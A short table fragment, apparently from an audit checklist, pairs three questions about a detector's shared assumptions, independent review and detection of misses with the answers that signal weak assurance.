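| Which assumption do most of the results share, and who checked it? | Nobody did, or the only check was a similar network |
| Who tried to refute the argument, and what did they find? | Only the development team reviewed it, or there is no record of objections |
| How would the company learn that the detector had missed someone? | Only from the detector's own output |
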